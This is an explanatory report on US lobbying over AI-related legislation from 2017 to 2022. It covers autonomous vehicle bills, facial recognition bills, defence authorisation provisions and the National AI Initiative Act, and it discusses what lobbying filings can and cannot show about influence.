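- Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Center for Auto Safety and the Consumer Federation of America were among the groups that sought stronger safety provisions. Critics worried that there would be too many exempt vehicles and that exemptions might weaken protection for people in a crash.
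- Labour unions were particularly opposed to self-driving trucks, which could put drivers out of work. The House bill left state rules on trucks alone.
- State officials wanted to protect their own powers. The National Governors Association was among the groups that joined the state legislatures' association in sending two letters while the bill was in the House, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017).

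The Congressional Research Service lists Public Citizen, which later produced two of the main counts of AI lobbying, among the groups that sought cybersecurity amendments to the Senate bill.

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017, and a Senate committee approved AV START unanimously that October. AV START then stalled. The Congressional Research Service links the delay to several crashes, including one on March 18, 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That crash added to existing resistance, as five senators had written to Senator John Thune four days earlier asking for changes on preemption, safety, cybersecurity and privacy.

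Supporters were still revising the bill at the end of the year. A staff draft, described in *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018), "further clarifies" that states and cities would keep their traditional authority over how vehicles operate. LegiScan's *US SB1885* (2017) records that the bill died in the Senate. In January 2019, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) told its clients that companies still faced a patchwork of state laws and voluntary federal guidance.

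The U.S. Chamber of Commerce kept lobbying on self-driving cars. Its report for the last quarter of 2020 listed "Potential legislation similar to S. 1885", and its report for the second quarter of 2022 named a new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 3711 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022).

### Facial recognition

Three bills from 2019 and 2020 took different approaches to facial recognition:

| Bill | Whose use it covered | What it would have done |
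|---|---|---|
| Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019 (S. 847) | Companies | Require a person's consent before a company collected facial recognition data |
| Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019 (S. 2878) | Federal agencies | Require a court order for prolonged tracking of a person |
| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020 | Mainly federal agencies | Halt use until Congress explicitly authorised it |

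None of these bills became law. The consent bill distinguished between "controllers", which decide how to process the data, and "processors", which handle it for them. Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Congress Moves to Regulate Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) traces this distinction to European privacy law.

At least one facial recognition vendor publicly supported regulating the technology. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Facefirst, Inc* lists the consent bill without giving the company's position, but Biometric Update's *FaceFirst helps US lawmakers draft facial recognition privacy regulations* reports that FaceFirst announced it was working with lawmakers to help the bill move forward. Its executives had met the office of Senator Roy Blunt, one of the bill's backers, and its chief executive, Peter Trepp, acknowledged "valid concerns" about the technology. This is the company's own account, and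 it does not show what changes FaceFirst may have wanted in the text.

Other filings are vaguer. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, hired the Klein/Johnson Group, a firm founded by former aides to Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn. The firm described its work as "education around facial recognition technology" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Clearview hires DC lobbyists to educate on face biometrics technology*), which could cover anything from a product demonstration to an argument against a ban.

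Some lobbying concerned government spending on the technology. The International Biometrics + Identity Association, whose members include the vendors NEC, IDEMIA and Cognitec, wanted Congress to fund a system for checking the identity of travellers leaving the country, according to Quartz. In 2022 the Chamber listed "funding for Facial Recognition Vendor Testing", a programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how well companies' software works. The Chamber had also lobbied on rules for the technology, listing the consent and warrant bills in 2020.

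Airline and cruise representatives and biometrics vendors supported facial recognition but had reservations about the Department of Homeland Security's programmes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition lobbying up 4X in last 6 months*.

The International Association of Chiefs of Police worked with the IJIS Institute, a police-technology group whose members include IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, on a 25-page catalogue of uses for facial recognition. One suggestion was to put the software on body cameras to alert officers when someone they had stopped resembled a mugshot in a database of wanted people. The catalogue shows that the association saw value in the technology, but it is not a position on any of the three bills.

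The chiefs' association, the National Sheriffs' Association and two groups representing large police forces and sheriffs' offices also lobbied on the issue, according to Biometric Update's *Critics of facial recognition out lobbying well known vendors*. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union endorsed the moratorium, and Biometric Update reported that the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability spent about $400,000. These figures don't reliably show which side lobbied harder, because both sides' totals may include spending on other issues.

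### Defence

Two annual bills matter for military AI. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises programmes, and the defence appropriations bill funds them. A lobbyist might want a new programme in the authorisation bill, funding for it in the appropriations bill, or a change to the rules on who may buy, sell or invest in a technology.

The authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018, contained several of these elements. According to Gibson Dunn (2018), it provided for a senior Defense Department official to coordinate AI work and a plan to bring AI into the armed forces. It also tightened foreign investment reviews and export controls for "emerging and foundational technologies", which the firm expected to include AI.

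The same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study the technology's importance for defence and advise the President and Congress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which published its final report in March 2021.

Two filings from 2020 show the difference between lobbying for money and lobbying on rules. One covers the first quarter and is probably from the University of California, judging by the address and signatory. The other, from the Chamber, covers the last quarter.

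| Filer | Topic in the filing | Money or rules? |
|---|---|---|
| University of California (probable) | "DOD artificial intelligence research funding issues" | Money |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "provisions on Artificial Intelligence Research & Development" in the fiscal 2021 authorisation act | Probably money, for research programmes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "export controls" | Rules |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Implementation of the 2018 law on foreign investment | Rules |

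The university listed its AI topic beside the defence appropriations bill, where the money would come from. It mentioned only research and research facilities in general beside the authorisation act.

The Chamber's two entries on rules appear under the Defense code and don't mention AI. It listed its AI topics under the budget and science codes. Searching only the Defense entries for "artificial intelligence" would therefore miss the Chamber's work on AI provisions in that year's main defence bill.

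Defence contractors had a commercial interest in these bills. Many AI provisions in the House's fiscal 2020 authorisation bill would have helped the Defense Department build a workforce able to design, buy and use AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Game Is Afoot* (2019). A department with more AI specialists would probably buy more AI. But a contractor that listed only the bill's number could equally have been lobbying on ships, aircraft or military pay.

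### Research

Early AI bills were modest. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of December 2017 would only have set up a committee to advise the government on matters such as competitiveness, jobs and ethics. By 2020 Congress was considering the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (H.R. 6216). According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020*, the bill would have provided nearly $6.5 billion over five years for AI research, education and technical standards, and was Congress's most ambitious attempt yet to advance AI. A related Senate bill, S. 1558, also proposed a national AI initiative.

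A university, probably the University of California, named H.R. 6216 in its report for early 2020, followed by the words "research and development issues". It also listed AI research as a separate topic. The university probably supported the bill, since research universities stood to gain from it, but the filing does not give a position.

Among business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was especially thorough in listing AI bills. Its report for late 2020 listed seven AI bills or sets of provisions under the science code alone, including H.R. 6216 and S. 1558, if paired House and Senate bills are counted once. In July 2020 the Chamber had written to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee in support of two AI bills (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2020). That letter is clearer evidence of its views than the list.

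The Chamber was also interested in how the government would regulate AI. It listed a draft White House memorandum, "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications", and funding for NIST's "artificial intelligence risk management framework". The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, so the Chamber was asking for money to help produce advice that its own members might follow.

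Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act as Division E of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The defence act became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed the override of President Trump's veto. The Chamber's report lists "provisions in Division E relating to AI". The law authorised the research spending, but Congress still had to provide the money in later appropriations bills, so universities and companies had a reason to keep lobbying after they had won the law.

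The AI in Government Act, which proposed a centre to help federal agencies adopt AI, took a similar route. Neither chamber had voted on it by the summer of 2020, according to Nixon Peabody's *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up* (2020). Congress enacted a version that December as part of a large spending law.

### Naming a bill and influencing it

The Chamber backed AV START, which failed in 2018, and AI research legislation, some of which passed in 2020. Its filings list both by bill number and title. The different results don't show that the Chamber gained influence between those years, because there are other possible explanations.

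AV START needed its own vote in the Senate, and it faced organised opposition and bad publicity after the crashes. The research initiative was part of a defence bill that Congress passes every year. It mostly offered money and coordination, and it did not take powers away from the states. The filings don't show whether it would have passed without the Chamber's help or needed that help to get into the defence bill at all.

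It is also hard to tell how much influence opponents had. Consumer Watchdog asked the Senate to halt AV START, and the bill went no further, but the group was one of many critics.

Even a change to a bill's text can have several possible causes. State groups wanted Congress to make clear that states would keep their traditional powers, and the December 2018 draft of AV START did so. But five senators had also asked for changes to the same part of the bill, and its sponsors needed votes. To credit the state groups with the change, a researcher would need evidence such as correspondence with the committee or an account from the staff who wrote the draft.
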